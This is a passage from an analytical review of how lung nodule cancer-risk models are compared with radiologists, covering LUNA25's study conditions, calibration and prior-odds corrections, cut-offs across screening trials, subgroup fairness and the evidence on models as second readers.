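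A later study, *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), did find an effect. In it, 33 radiologists searched 47 chest X-rays for cancer, and the investigators varied the radiologists' expectations through the clinical history. Higher expectations led to overcalling, or reporting abnormalities that are not there. A reason to suspect cancer in a particular patient may well influence a radiologist more than an announcement about the whole set.

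These findings can be reconciled, because a reader's threshold can move while their ranking of cases stays much the same. The effect therefore probably has little influence on the AUCs in the lung comparisons. It is more likely to affect how the radiologists divided nodules into low, intermediate and high risk. LUNA25's figures of 12 per cent more cancers and 20 per cent fewer false alarms are measured against those decisions, so radiologists who expected fewer cancers might have given a different baseline.

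Research on this is sparse. *Systematic review: bias in imaging studies* (2011) screened 11,247 abstracts and found 12 usable studies. Only three examined prevalence, and two of those used far fewer cases of disease than enriched sets often contain.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

The most direct way to test whether study conditions affect radiologists' decisions is to compare their decisions at work with their decisions about the same images in a study. Researchers have done this for mammograms, with conflicting results.

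In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had first read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (p < 0.01). If the same held for lung nodules, LUNA25 would underestimate radiologists' performance and exaggerate how much they vary.

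Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found the opposite tendency. Ten Australian screen readers each reread up to 200 of their own cases. Their median performance was higher in the study than it had been at work, though the change was significant in only four of 15 individual comparisons. Agreement between the two occasions, measured by Kendall's coefficient (1 means identical rankings), was 0.72 when the readers reread the images in their own clinic and 0.73 in a laboratory, both with prior images. Without prior images it was 0.69. A separate group who read the same set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77, so the study setting added little to the readers' ordinary inconsistency.

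Soh and colleagues think Gur's readers may have done better in the clinic because they had computer-aided diagnosis there and not in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues' own result also has a weakness, because ten of the 20 cancers in a full test set were ones the reader had missed at work, and a second look at such cases would probably find more cancers wherever it took place. The researchers also mention a pressure that exists only in practice, where readers are expected under Australian standards to recall no more than 10 per cent of women at a first screening and 5 per cent at later ones.

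Neither study involved CT or lung nodules, and the direction of any laboratory effect is uncertain. Soh's results suggest that studies describe groups better than individuals, since agreement was noticeably weaker for some readers than for others. The average score of 65 radiologists therefore probably applies to clinical practice better than the claim that a model outscored 62 of them.

### Clinical facts

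LUNA25's readers knew each patient's age and sex, but not the symptoms, earlier cancers or recent infections that a doctor would usually know about. Kim and colleagues gave their readers only the images. In the 2017 study, the readers judged only what they could see, while the PanCan formula also used information they lacked, including family history. This gave the formula only a small advantage, because the predictors other than size added little to its AUC.

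Knowing a patient's medical history can make radiologists less accurate. *Interpreting mammograms, radiologists less accurate in detecting breast cancer* (University of Washington, 1996) describes a study in which alarming histories led to extra tests for women without cancer, while unremarkable ones falsely reassured radiologists about women who had it. The investigators still wanted radiologists to have the history, but suggested reading it only after forming a first impression of the images.

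In Google's 2019 study, the model did better than the radiologists on single scans, even though only the radiologists had the patients' clinical histories. In studies where radiologists lack histories, this is therefore unlikely to explain all of a model's lead. It could explain part of it, especially for nodules caused by infection, which can look like cancer on a single scan.

### The case for standard conditions

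One reason to test radiologists in this artificial way is that they and the models score the same nodules with nearly the same information, so neither side can do better because it had easier patients. The test is also repeatable, as Peeters and colleagues emphasise when they call their framework "standardized and transparent". The organisers can run new models on the same 300 nodules and compare them with the same 65 radiologists.

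Comparisons with ordinary hospital reports also have problems. In a British study that Geppert and colleagues reviewed, two radiographers with no experience of reporting chest CT read 735 scans with the help of software. The investigators compared these readings with the original reports by five radiologists, who had 5 to 28 years' experience. The design cannot separate the effects of the software, the people and the setting.

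Withholding clinical facts puts radiologists at a greater disadvantage than models, even though defenders of standard conditions can point out that many models lack those facts too. The Radboud network, for example, takes only the image as input. A radiologist who learns that a patient had pneumonia last month can use the information, whereas a network with no input for it cannot. LUNA25 is therefore a fair comparison of how radiologists and models judge an image, but a less fair one of what each could contribute in a hospital. Its protocol, *Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists for Lung Cancer Screening in CT*, explicitly leaves out how a model would fit into clinical work. To measure the effect of the missing facts, investigators could have the same radiologists score the same nodules twice, some months apart, once with the patient's records and once without.

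## Probabilities, thresholds and real cancer rates

LUNA25 and the other comparisons mainly measured ranking, meaning whether cancers get higher scores than benign nodules. But a doctor with one patient needs to know how likely the nodule is to be cancer, and whether that is likely enough to justify an early repeat scan or a referral. A model with a high AUC can get both wrong.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 nodules a 10 per cent risk of cancer, and 100 of them turn out to be cancers. If its other scores are equally accurate, the model is well calibrated. Halving every score does not change the order of the nodules, so the AUC stays the same. But the stated risk for those 1,000 nodules is now 5 per cent, half the true rate. Under the published PanCan cut-offs, their next scan would come after a year instead of three months, giving the 100 cancers nine more months to grow.

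A hospital that knew the model's scores had been halved could also halve its threshold, from 6 to 3 per cent, and every patient would get the same care as before. Good decisions therefore require either correct probabilities or a threshold that suits the model's scores.

Two methods with the same AUC can also lead to different decisions. *A Comparison of the PanCan Model and Lung-RADS to Assess Cancer Probability* (2021) applied both methods to 6,956 NLST participants with solid nodules. Both had an AUC of 0.84, but they differed significantly in which nodules they rated as having a risk of at least 5 per cent. Part of the reason is that Lung-RADS has no category for risks between 2 and 5 per cent. Category 3 corresponds to a risk of 1 to 2 per cent, and category 4A to 5 to 15 per cent. The PanCan model gave 543 people a risk of 3 to 5 per cent, and Lung-RADS placed them in categories ranging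 from 2 to 4. Forty-one of these people had invasive procedures, which were unnecessary for 23 of them because their nodules were benign.

### What the 2017 scores say about calibration

In the 2017 comparison, the median score for the cancers was 50 per cent from the readers and 18.5 per cent from the PanCan model. Calibration depends on all the nodules with a given score, including the benign ones, so the readers' higher median for the cancers does not show that they were better calibrated. If 100 nodules look alike and 20 are cancers, a scorer who gives each of them 20 per cent is perfectly calibrated. A scorer who gives each of them 50 per cent has a higher median for the cancers but overstates the risk by a factor of 2.5.

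*Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* (2025) could lead readers to make the same mistake. It describes 130 hospital patients, all with lung cancer, and calls it surprising that 51 of them had a PanCan risk below 10 per cent. A group in which everyone has cancer cannot show whether those scores were too low. Even if the scores are correct, about 50 of every 1,000 people with a score of 5 per cent should have cancer. The finding is still a good reason not to discharge everyone who scores below 10 per cent.

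Even with the benign nodules included, the correct scores in the 2017 study are unclear. Cancers made up about a third of the nodules in each comparison, but under 3 per cent in the NLST. The PanCan formula estimates risk for people at screening, so it should give scores that are too low for a set with so many added cancers. Readers were supposed to estimate what share of similar-looking nodules would be malignant, but the instructions did not specify whether this meant nodules in the study or in ordinary screening. Readers also used the scale in different ways. Van Riel and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two kinds of score directly.

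### The same test at two cancer rates

The proportion of cancers also determines what a positive result means. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent:

| | A third are cancers | 1% are cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 100 | 100 |
| Benign nodules | 200 | 9,900 |
| Cancers that test positive | 90 | 90 |
| Benign nodules that test positive | 40 | 1,980 |
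| Share of positive results that are cancer | 69% | 4% |

The positive predictive value, in the last row, falls from 69 to 4 per cent, although the test is equally good at recognising cancers and benign nodules in both columns.

In *External validation and recalibration of the Brock model*, Winter, Aberle and Hsu (2019) tested the PanCan model on 7,879 nodules from first-round NLST scans, of which 2.8 per cent were malignant. At a cut-off of 6.5 per cent, sensitivity was 80 per cent and specificity 90 per cent, but only 18 per cent of the positive nodules were cancers. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 79 per cent of the positive nodules would be cancers in a set like LUNA25's, where a third of all nodules are cancers.

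### Adjusting a probability to a new cancer rate

A probability that is correct in an enriched set is usually too high for screening. The standard correction uses the prior odds, which are the number of cancers divided by the number of benign nodules:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Take a nodule with a correct risk of 50 per cent in a set where a third of the nodules are cancers. To convert this to a population where 1 per cent are cancers:

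1. The old odds are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.
2. The old prior odds are 1/2, and the new ones are 1/99.
3. The new odds are 1 × (1/99) / (1/2) = 0.0202.
4. The new risk is 0.0202 / 1.0202, or about 2 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the two populations differ only in their proportion of cancers, with similar cancers and similar benign nodules in both. Size matching breaks this assumption because it selects benign nodules that are larger than those in ordinary screening.

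The German trial that González Maldonado and colleagues analysed shows how large the error can be. On first scans, 1.1 per cent of all nodules were malignant, but the rate was 21 per cent for nodules over 10 mm and 0.05 per cent for those under 5 mm. In a perfectly size-matched set with one cancer for every two benign nodules, an average nodule of any size has a 33 per cent risk. The correction would change this to 1.1 per cent at every size, which is about 19 times too low for nodules over 10 mm and about 20 times too high for those under 5 mm.

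A better correction would use the prior odds for nodules of the same size. In the German trial, 18 nodules over 10 mm were cancers and 67 were benign, so a large nodule with a 50 per cent risk in the matched set would have a risk of about 35 per cent in screening, not 2 per cent.

### The cut-offs in guidelines

Guidelines use the probability of cancer to decide follow-up, but they disagree on the cut-offs. According to *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, a 2025 recommendation from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, some experts let people wait for the next annual scan only if their risk of cancer within a year is below 1 per cent, while others accept up to 6 per cent. For the indeterminate group, who need an earlier repeat scan, some guidelines use a reference risk of 2 to 3 per cent and others use one as high as 10 to 30 per cent. Two programmes could therefore estimate the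 same 5 per cent risk for a nodule but recommend different follow-up.

The PanCan cut-offs of 6 and 30 per cent are at the upper end of these ranges. For nodules found outside screening, 5 and 65 per cent are common limits for low and high risk.

Choosing a cut-off means accepting a certain number of false alarms for each cancer. Among nodules with a true risk of exactly 6 per cent, the ratio of benign nodules to cancers is about 16 to one. At 30 per cent, it is about 2.3 to one, and at 65 per cent there are nearly two cancers for each benign nodule. A high ratio of benign nodules to cancers is reasonable for a repeat scan, which does little harm, but not for surgery. If the scores are poorly calibrated, the programme will accept a different ratio from the one it chose.

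### The Radboud network in three European trials

Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues, in *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk* (2025), examined both ranking and a threshold. They tested the Radboud network on first scans from the Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian trials. The 4,146 participants had a median age of 58 and a median smoking history of 38 pack-years, and 78 per cent were men. These are the AUCs:

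| Nodules | Cancers diagnosed | Network | PanCan | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | within one year | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| All sizes | within two years | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| All sizes | throughout screening | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 5 to 15 mm | within one year | 0.95 | 0.91 | below 0.05 |
| 5 to 15 mm | within two years | 0.94 | 0.88 | below 0.05 |
| 5 to 15 mm | throughout screening | 0.90 | 0.86 | below 0.05 |
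| Size-matched | throughout screening | 0.79 | 0.60 | below 0.01 |

The network had little or no advantage across nodules of all sizes combined. Its advantage was clearer for nodules of 5 to 15 mm, the group in which doctors most often order short-term follow-up.

For nodules of 5 to 15 mm, Antonissen and colleagues also compared the two models at thresholds low enough to include every cancer diagnosed within a year. The network classified 68.1 per cent of the benign cases as low risk, compared with 47.4 per cent for the PanCan model. Its false positive rate was therefore 39 per cent lower in relative terms (31.9 per cent of benign cases, compared with 52.6 per cent). Across the 2,086 benign nodules of this size, that would mean about 430 fewer false positives.

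This result is more useful than an AUC because it shows how many people a programme might spare an early repeat scan. Some of the cancers diagnosed after the first year may have fallen below the threshold, but the people who had them would still have had their next routine scan.

### Would the threshold work elsewhere?

The result probably overstates how well the models would perform in future patients, because the investigators set each threshold using the same cancers on which they then measured sensitivity. For each model, the highest threshold that includes every cancer is the lowest score any cancer received, so a single cancer determines it. If the PanCan model's lowest-scoring cancer had scored somewhat higher, the threshold would have been higher and the model would have classified more benign nodules as low risk. The gap between 68.1 and 47.4 per cent may therefore depend heavily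 on two nodules.

A sensitivity of 100 per cent in the test also does not mean that the threshold will catch every cancer in new patients. If it rested on 50 cancers, there would be a one in 51 chance that the next similar cancer scored below all of them. The true sensitivity could easily be as low as 94 per cent. (LUNA25 also set its model's thresholds on the test nodules, to match the radiologists' sensitivity or specificity, but those thresholds did not depend on one extreme score.)

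Choosing the threshold on separate data gives a fairer test. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (2026) chose its threshold on one part of the LIDC collection and tested it on another. At a threshold of 0.23, sensitivity was 91.7 per cent on the nodules used to choose it and 87.2 per cent on the held-out ones. Chance could explain the drop, since the held-out set had only 47 nodules labelled malignant from radiologists' ratings. Because both parts came from the same collection, the test gives little evidence of how the model would perform at new hospitals.

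Thresholds can shift much more between screening trials. González Maldonado and colleagues compared the PanCan model's results in the German trial with those that White and colleagues had reported for the NLST:

| PanCan cut-off | Sensitivity, German trial | Sensitivity, NLST | Specificity, German trial | Specificity, NLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 97% | 92% | 77% |
| 5% | 69% | 93% | 97% | 89% |
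| 10% | 50% | 85% | 99% | 94% |

The same formula with the same cut-off of 10 per cent found 85 per cent of the cancers in one trial and half in the other. The German sensitivities are uncertain because they depend on only 32 cancers, but the specificities, which depend on thousands of benign nodules, also differed between the trials. The formula generally gave higher scores in the NLST, probably in part because the NLST did not count nodules under 4 mm and the German trial had no data on family history.

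A cut-off for one model may also be wrong for another. RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025) shows two nodules from the European test on which the models disagreed. For a 6.8 mm cancer in a 71-year-old man, the network estimated a risk of 15.9 per cent and the PanCan model 1.2 per cent. For a 19 mm benign nodule in a 50-year-old woman, the network estimated 4.7 per cent and the PanCan model 32.7 per cent. If the PanCan cut-offs had been applied to the network's scores, the man would have returned after three months instead of at least a year, and the woman would have avoided a referral. However, the investigators picked these nodules to illustrate the network's advantage, and the cut-offs were not designed for its scores.

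In the network's training set, 7.8 per cent of the nodules were malignant, compared with 2.3 per cent in the European trials. If the network's scores are correct for the training set, the prior-odds formula reduces the man's estimated risk from 15.9 per cent to about 5 per cent, and his next scan would be in a year. That correction may be too large, because many of the extra benign nodules in the European trials were probably tiny and unlike his. Antonissen, the lead researcher, told RSNA that the network needs prospective testing, on patients who have yet to be screened, before its clinical value is clear.

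### Calibration in new groups of patients

Studies of new models often focus more on ranking than on calibration. Li counts a model as validated if its AUC exceeds 0.75 in a separate group of patients, regardless of how accurate its probabilities are. Winter and colleagues listed ten earlier tests of the PanCan model on new data. All ten reported an AUC, but only four examined calibration. In a review described by AJMC (2026), the reviewers judged none of the models they covered ready for clinical use. They wanted researchers to prioritize validating or updating established tools, including the PanCan model.

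Papers can play down poor calibration. *Segmentation-Guided Hybrid Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection and Risk Prediction* describes a 2026 network's probabilities as "generally well aligned with true malignancy likelihoods", but reports an expected calibration error of 0.209. Investigators calculate this error by grouping nodules by score, finding the gap between the average score and the actual cancer rate in each group, and averaging the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The network's probabilities therefore differed from actual cancer rates by about 21 percentage points on average, which makes cut-offs of 6 and 30 per cent almost meaningless.

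The paper also compared net benefit with and without a calibration step. Net benefit is the number of cancers found minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by the odds of cancer at the cut-off. The calibrated scores had a higher net benefit, especially at cut-offs between 10 and 40 per cent.

Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, applied three models to 5,911 NLST scans, 581 of them from people with cancer. Each scan received the score of its highest-scoring nodule, except from Sybil, which scores the whole scan. Combining the published figures for men and women gives these results at a cut-off of 6 per cent:

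| Model | Sensitivity at 6% | Specificity at 6% | Cut-off needed for 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud network | 88% | 70% | 4.9% |
| PanCan | 70% | 74% | 1.5% |
| Sybil, one-year risk | 58% | 90% | 0.3% |

A programme that replaced the Radboud network with Sybil and kept the same cut-off would miss many more cancers. Sybil predicts cancer within one year, so its scores should be lower than those of a model that predicts cancer over a longer period, and the difference does not prove that Sybil is badly calibrated. Sybil's developers adjusted its scores using isotonic regression, which replaces raw scores with observed cancer rates while never letting a higher raw score produce a lower probability. But such an adjustment is based on the patients whose data the developers used, and may not fit others.

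Gaur and colleagues also found that the same threshold can affect groups of patients differently. The PanCan model ranked scans about equally well for men and women, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.78, but at the cut-off for 90 per cent sensitivity overall, it correctly classified 50 per cent of cancer-free scans from men and only 37 per cent from women. Much of this difference probably arises because the model multiplies a woman's odds of cancer by 1.82. When Winter and colleagues re-estimated this multiplier on NLST nodules, it was only about 1.2, and the data were compatible with sex having no effect.

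For the Radboud network, the clearest difference was between Black and White participants. At the threshold for 90 per cent specificity, it identified 69 per cent of the scans with cancer from White participants and 39 per cent of those from Black participants. Only 28 scans with cancer came from Black participants, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Comparing sensitivities at a fixed cut-off can also mislead. Piskorski, Debic and colleagues (2025), in *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules*, found that a different deep network was more sensitive than the PanCan model at cut-offs of both 5 and 65 per cent. The network probably ranked the nodules better, since its AUC was also higher. But the PanCan model rarely scores a nodule above 50 per cent, as van Riel and colleagues note, so it can identify almost no cancers at the 65 per cent cut-off.

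### Formulas from clinics and from screening

The older German and American results give the most detail about how calibration fails. González Maldonado and colleagues compared observed cancer rates on first scans with the predictions of the PanCan model and of three formulas from clinics. The clinic formulas came from the Mayo Clinic, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and a Peking University hospital:

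| Nodule size | Observed | PanCan | Mayo | VA | Peking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mm | 0.05% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 20.7% | 24.5% |
| 5 to under 8 mm | 0.7% | 0.9% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 27.6% |
| 8 to 10 mm | 6.4% | 3.5% | 10.6% | 29.7% | 34.8% |
| Over 10 mm | 21.2% | 14.7% | 29.1% | 48.9% | 52.3% |
| All nodules | 1.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| AUC | | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The VA formula would count as validated under Li's definition, even though it overstated the average risk by a factor of about 20. The three clinic formulas were based on patients who were much more likely to have cancer than people at screening, and their estimates reflect that higher rate.

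The PanCan model's average predicted risk was almost exactly right, though its predictions were somewhat low for the larger nodules. With so few cancers, that shortfall could be due to chance. The model passed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, the investigators' main statistical test of calibration, but this is weak support because the test often fails to detect real errors, as Winter and colleagues point out. None of the models was well calibrated for nodules that first appeared in later screening rounds.

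In the NLST, the PanCan model overestimated risk. Its average prediction was about 4 per cent, compared with an actual rate of 2.8 per cent. Winter and colleagues measured the error by fitting a new equation to the formula's sum L:

corrected L = a + b × L

Perfect calibration would give a = 0 and b = 1. A negative a means the predictions are too high overall, and a b below 1 means they are too extreme. The result was a = −0.59 and b = 0.97, so the formula's predictions had about the right spread but were too high overall.

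The simplest correction keeps b at 1 and changes only the constant, which gave a = −0.54. This multiplies all the odds by 0.58 and leaves the AUC at 0.905. A predicted risk of 20 per cent becomes 13 per cent, and one of 6 per cent becomes 3.6 per cent. Without the correction, a programme that wanted to recall people at a true risk of 6 per cent would have to set its cut-off at about 10 per cent.

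Part of the overestimate may come from the length of follow-up. Winter and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed within two years, but the Canadian study behind the formula followed people for about two to four years. When Winter and colleagues extended the period to four years, the overestimate shrank because more people had been diagnosed.

The inputs also differed between the two studies. NLST radiologists recorded spiculation in 13 per cent of nodules, compared with 2.8 per cent in the Canadian study, and emphysema in 33 per cent of participants, compared with 60 per cent. Re-estimating every weight on the NLST data raised the odds ratio for spiculation from 2.17 to about 4.3 and reduced the effect of emphysema to almost nothing. The best updated formula, which also included smoking history, had an AUC of 0.914, not significantly higher than the original's 0.905, but its probabilities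 matched the observed cancer rates much better.

A screening programme with enough records of its own could make the same corrections. Winter and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 200 cancers for testing a model on new patients. At the German rate of 1.1 per cent, finding 200 cancers would mean following about 18,000 nodules.

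## Computer models as second readers

A hospital that buys a risk model will probably show its scores to radiologists instead of acting on them directly. LUNA25 did not test how well a radiologist and a model would do together. In other studies, readers usually became more accurate when they could see a model's output, but in one of them, American radiologists using the software still did worse than the software alone. These studies did not measure whether patients benefited.

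### Ways to combine a radiologist and a model

Software can enter the reading of a scan at different points:

- As a second reader, it shows its score only after the radiologist has recorded a first judgement, which the radiologist may then revise.
- As a concurrent reader, it shows the score from the start.
- As a first reader, it analyses the scan before anyone has looked at it, and the radiologist checks only what it has marked.
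- In triage, it sorts whole scans, for example by moving suspicious ones to the front of the queue or setting aside those in which it detects no nodules.

The radiologist still examines the whole scan when software serves as a second or concurrent reader. If the software reads first, or is used for triage that sets scans aside, nobody may ever see a nodule it missed, so these uses need much stronger evidence.

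Manufacturers and regulators do not always distinguish between the terms. Innolitics' *syngo.CT Lung CAD (Version VD30)*, a page on a website that reproduces US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decisions, lists a nodule detector for use as a "concurrent first reader" or a second reader.

Second reading seems to take longer, but the evidence is weak. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 studies, 13 of them about finding nodules. In the detection studies that recorded time, radiologists were 11 to 30 per cent faster with a concurrent reader and 11 to 26 per cent slower with a second reader. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of detection studies and found that second reading added 78 seconds per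 case on average, but the data were compatible with anything from 58 seconds less to 213 seconds more.

An advantage of second reading for research is that radiologists record their judgment before seeing the score. With a concurrent reader, researchers cannot tell afterwards whether the score changed that judgment.

### The argument for a second reader

The case for using a model like LUNA25's winner as a second reader sounds simple: it ranks nodules better than the average radiologist, so radiologists should consult it. But this conclusion depends on several assumptions:

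1. The model's advantage holds in the screening programme, where radiologists often have prior scans and medical records.
2. The model and the radiologist make mistakes on different nodules. Otherwise the radiologist adds nothing, and the programme could use the model's score alone.
3. Radiologists follow the score more often when it is right than when it is wrong.
4. Their revised estimates change what happens to patients.
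5. Patients are better off as a result.

A stand-alone comparison such as LUNA25 provides some evidence for the first assumption and hardly any for the others.

### One system in two countries

Whether a model has an advantage depends on the patients and on the radiologists it is compared with. Kiraly and colleagues tested the same Google system in the United States and Japan. The American part had 330 patients, 124 of them with cancer, and the Japanese part had 297, of whom 17 had cancer. Six experienced radiologists in each country read every case twice, a month apart, once with the software and once without. (Two of the Americans left midway, and two others took their places.)

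The system worked as a concurrent reader, although radiologists could choose when to reveal its results. It circled up to three suspicious regions and described in words how suspicious each region and the whole scan were.

| | American study | Japanese study |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, readers alone | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| AUC, readers with software | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| AUC, software alone | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity, without and with software | 67.3% and 67.5% | 98% and 100% |
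| Specificity, without and with software | 57% and 63% | 23% and 30% |

Sensitivity and specificity here depend on the threshold for a positive result in each country's own scoring system. Specificity rose significantly in both countries, and sensitivity did not change significantly in either. The readers' AUC rose by 0.023 in both, but only the American increase was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Even the American result is modest evidence, because the investigators used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

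The system ranked patients better than the unaided Americans but worse than the unaided Japanese. The two groups read different scans, so this doesn't show that the Japanese radiologists were more skilled. Kiraly and colleagues point out that the system was trained only on North American data, and that some of the Japanese scans were made with equipment and settings not represented in that data. The Japanese cancers also included more part-solid nodules. With 17 cancers, the system's AUC in Japan could have been anywhere from 0.78 to 0.97, so it may not have been worse than the radiologists there. Still, a screening programme can't assume that a model that beat radiologists elsewhere will also beat the programme's own.

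The study's difficult cases also made the benefit look larger than it would be in ordinary screening. When Kiraly and colleagues reweighted their NLST cases to match the trial's whole population, specificity rose by 3.4 percentage points (from 83 to 86 per cent) instead of 5.5. Among 1,000 people without cancer, that would mean 34 fewer positive screens instead of 55.

### What a radiologist can add to a better model

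Even if a model is better than the radiologist, the two may do better together than the model does alone. How much better depends on the correlation between their scores. The calculation resembles the earlier one for panels of readers. Each AUC first becomes a distance d, the gap between the average cancer and the average benign nodule in standard deviations:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

LUNA25's AUCs of 0.78 and 0.70 give distances of 1.09 for the model and 0.74 for the radiologist. If r is the correlation between their scores among the cancers, and likewise among the benign nodules, then:

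AUC with equal weights = Φ( (d₁ + d₂) / (2√(1 + r)) )

AUC with the best weights = Φ( √( (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (2(1 − r²)) ) )

| Correlation | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| 0.3 | 0.789 | 0.797 |
| 0.5 | 0.773 | 0.785 |
| 0.7 | 0.759 | 0.780 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a radiologist who weighted the model's opinion and their own equally would do slightly worse than the model alone. The best possible weighting would improve on the model by only 0.005. At 0.7, the average radiologist could add nothing useful. These figures assume bell-shaped scores with equal spreads. They also apply to LUNA25's conditions. Radiologists with prior scans and medical records that the model lacked would have more to contribute.

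Nobody has published the correlation for LUNA25. Individual cases show that models and clinicians do not make all the same mistakes. In the 2021 Danish comparison, the Radboud network recognised a part-solid cancer that most of the clinicians did not suspect, and missed another that most of them found moderately suspicious.

The Japanese results also suggest that the software and the readers make different mistakes. Readers with the software had a higher AUC than either alone. The software ranked patients less well overall than the readers did, but its "highly suspicious" category contained 47 per cent of the cancers, compared with 38 per cent in the readers' own most suspicious category. Specificity was about 99 per cent for both. With so few cancers, however, the gap between 47 and 38 per cent is only one or two patients.

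### Twelve readers and 300 nodules

Kim and colleagues' study of agreement among 12 readers was also one of the most detailed tests of a second reader for judging malignancy. It used 300 nodules, 5 to 30 mm across, half of which were malignant. The model, a deep network from the British company Optellum, gives each nodule a score from 1 to 10. A chart beside the score showed how common cancer is at each score in a population where 30 per cent of nodules are malignant.

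For each nodule, the reader estimated the risk of cancer and picked one of six next steps, ranging from no action to surgery. After the software locked these answers and displayed the score, the reader gave a new estimate and recommendation.

The readers' average AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.89 (p < 0.001), and all 12 improved. Kim and colleagues also calculated sensitivity and specificity at two risk thresholds from American guidelines, 5 and 65 per cent. The guidelines recommend follow-up scans below the lower threshold and PET/CT or a non-surgical biopsy between the two. Doctors may consider a surgical biopsy above 65 per cent.

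| | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at 5% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| Specificity at 5% | 37.4% | 42.3% |
| Sensitivity at 65% | 52.6% | 63.1% |
| Specificity at 65% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| Agreement on risk category (kappa) | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Agreement on the next step (kappa) | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Twelve readers each assessed 150 cancers, giving 1,800 readings. They estimated the risk of cancer at below 5 per cent in 107 of these readings before seeing the model's score and in 38 afterwards. In the 1,800 readings of benign nodules, they estimated the risk at above 65 per cent in 228 before seeing the score and in 181 afterwards. On the screening scans in the set, the AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.92, about as much as on the other scans, though only 37 of the nodules on the screening scans were cancers.

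Readers always saw the score after making their first judgement, and no group took a second look without it. Some of the improvement may come from looking again. A second look alone probably does not explain a gain of 0.07, but the study cannot separate the two effects. Optellum funded the study, but authors who neither worked nor consulted for the company analysed the data.

Better agreement is limited evidence that the readers became more accurate, because all 12 saw the same model score for each nodule. Their estimates would have moved closer together even if the score had been wrong. If they had all copied it, they would have agreed perfectly but been no more accurate than the model.

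### Did the readers beat the model?

To judge whether the readers contributed anything, we need to know how well the model did alone on the same nodules. An FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics gives an AUC of 0.867 for the model alone (confidence interval 0.811 to 0.916). The test set was very probably the one the readers scored, because it also had 300 cases, 150 of them malignant, and was labelled "RS300", but the summary does not state this outright.

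The FDA summary also gives each reader's AUC. Only one of the 12 readers had a higher AUC than the model before seeing its scores, but 11 did afterwards. The readers' average AUC with the scores was 0.888, which was 0.021 higher than the model's. This suggests that readers and model together were better than the model alone, but the summary includes no test of that difference. The 11 readers' results are also not independent, since they all saw the same nodules and scores.

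According to the earlier formula, the best possible combination of this model and an average reader would have an AUC of 0.89 if their scores had a correlation of 0.4. The readers may therefore have used the model's score well. If the true correlation was lower, they could have done better.

The three readers with the lowest initial AUCs gained 0.107 on average, and the three with the highest gained 0.037. The readers' AUCs ranged from 0.753 to 0.875 before they saw the score and from 0.852 to 0.902 afterwards. Years of experience did not predict a reader's initial AUC. The lowest belonged to a lung specialist with 19 years' experience and the highest to one with three years.

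### Following the score when it is wrong

Readers can improve without using any judgement about when to trust a model. Suppose a reader and a model disagree about 100 nodules, and the model is right about 60 of them. The reader's final accuracy depends on how they respond:

| Reader's response to the score | Right after seeing it |
|---|---|
| Never changes their mind | 40 |
| Changes it half the time, at random | 50 |
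| Always accepts the score | 60 |
| Accepts 50 of the 60 right scores and 10 of the 40 wrong ones | 80 |

A reader who always accepts the model's score improves from 40 to 60 by copying. Only a result above 60 shows that the reader can tell the model's good scores from its bad ones. According to the FDA summary of Optellum's study, when readers changed their estimates, they mostly changed them in the right direction. Copying a model that was usually right would produce the same pattern, so comparing the aided readers' AUC with the model's own AUC is more informative.

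The American readers in Kiraly and colleagues' study had an average AUC of 0.72 when they used the software, compared with 0.75 for the software alone. Only one of them did slightly better than the software. The gap could be due to chance, but these readers may well have trusted the software too little.

Another strong model helped radiologists only a little in RELIVE, a study by the French company Median Technologies. Sixteen American radiologists read scans from 480 patients, 160 of whom had cancer. Each group of four radiologists read 120 patients' scans twice, with and without the software, at least 28 days apart. With the software, their AUC rose from 0.828 to 0.843 and their specificity from 65 to 70 per cent, according to an ESR conference abstract from March 2026. In Bodard and colleagues' NLST comparison, the company's model on its own had an AUC 0.085 higher than the radiologists'.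 The patients differed between the studies, and the version of the model may have too, but a model that far outperforms radiologists evidently does not necessarily help them much.

The opposite problem is over-reliance, also called automation bias, in which a radiologist abandons a correct judgement because the software's score contradicts it. The most dangerous case in screening is a low score for a cancer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nodules are cancers, and a model gives low scores to four of the cancers and to 880 of the 980 benign nodules. More than 99 per cent of the low scores are correct, so a radiologist would learn from experience to trust them, even though one in five cancers receives a low score.

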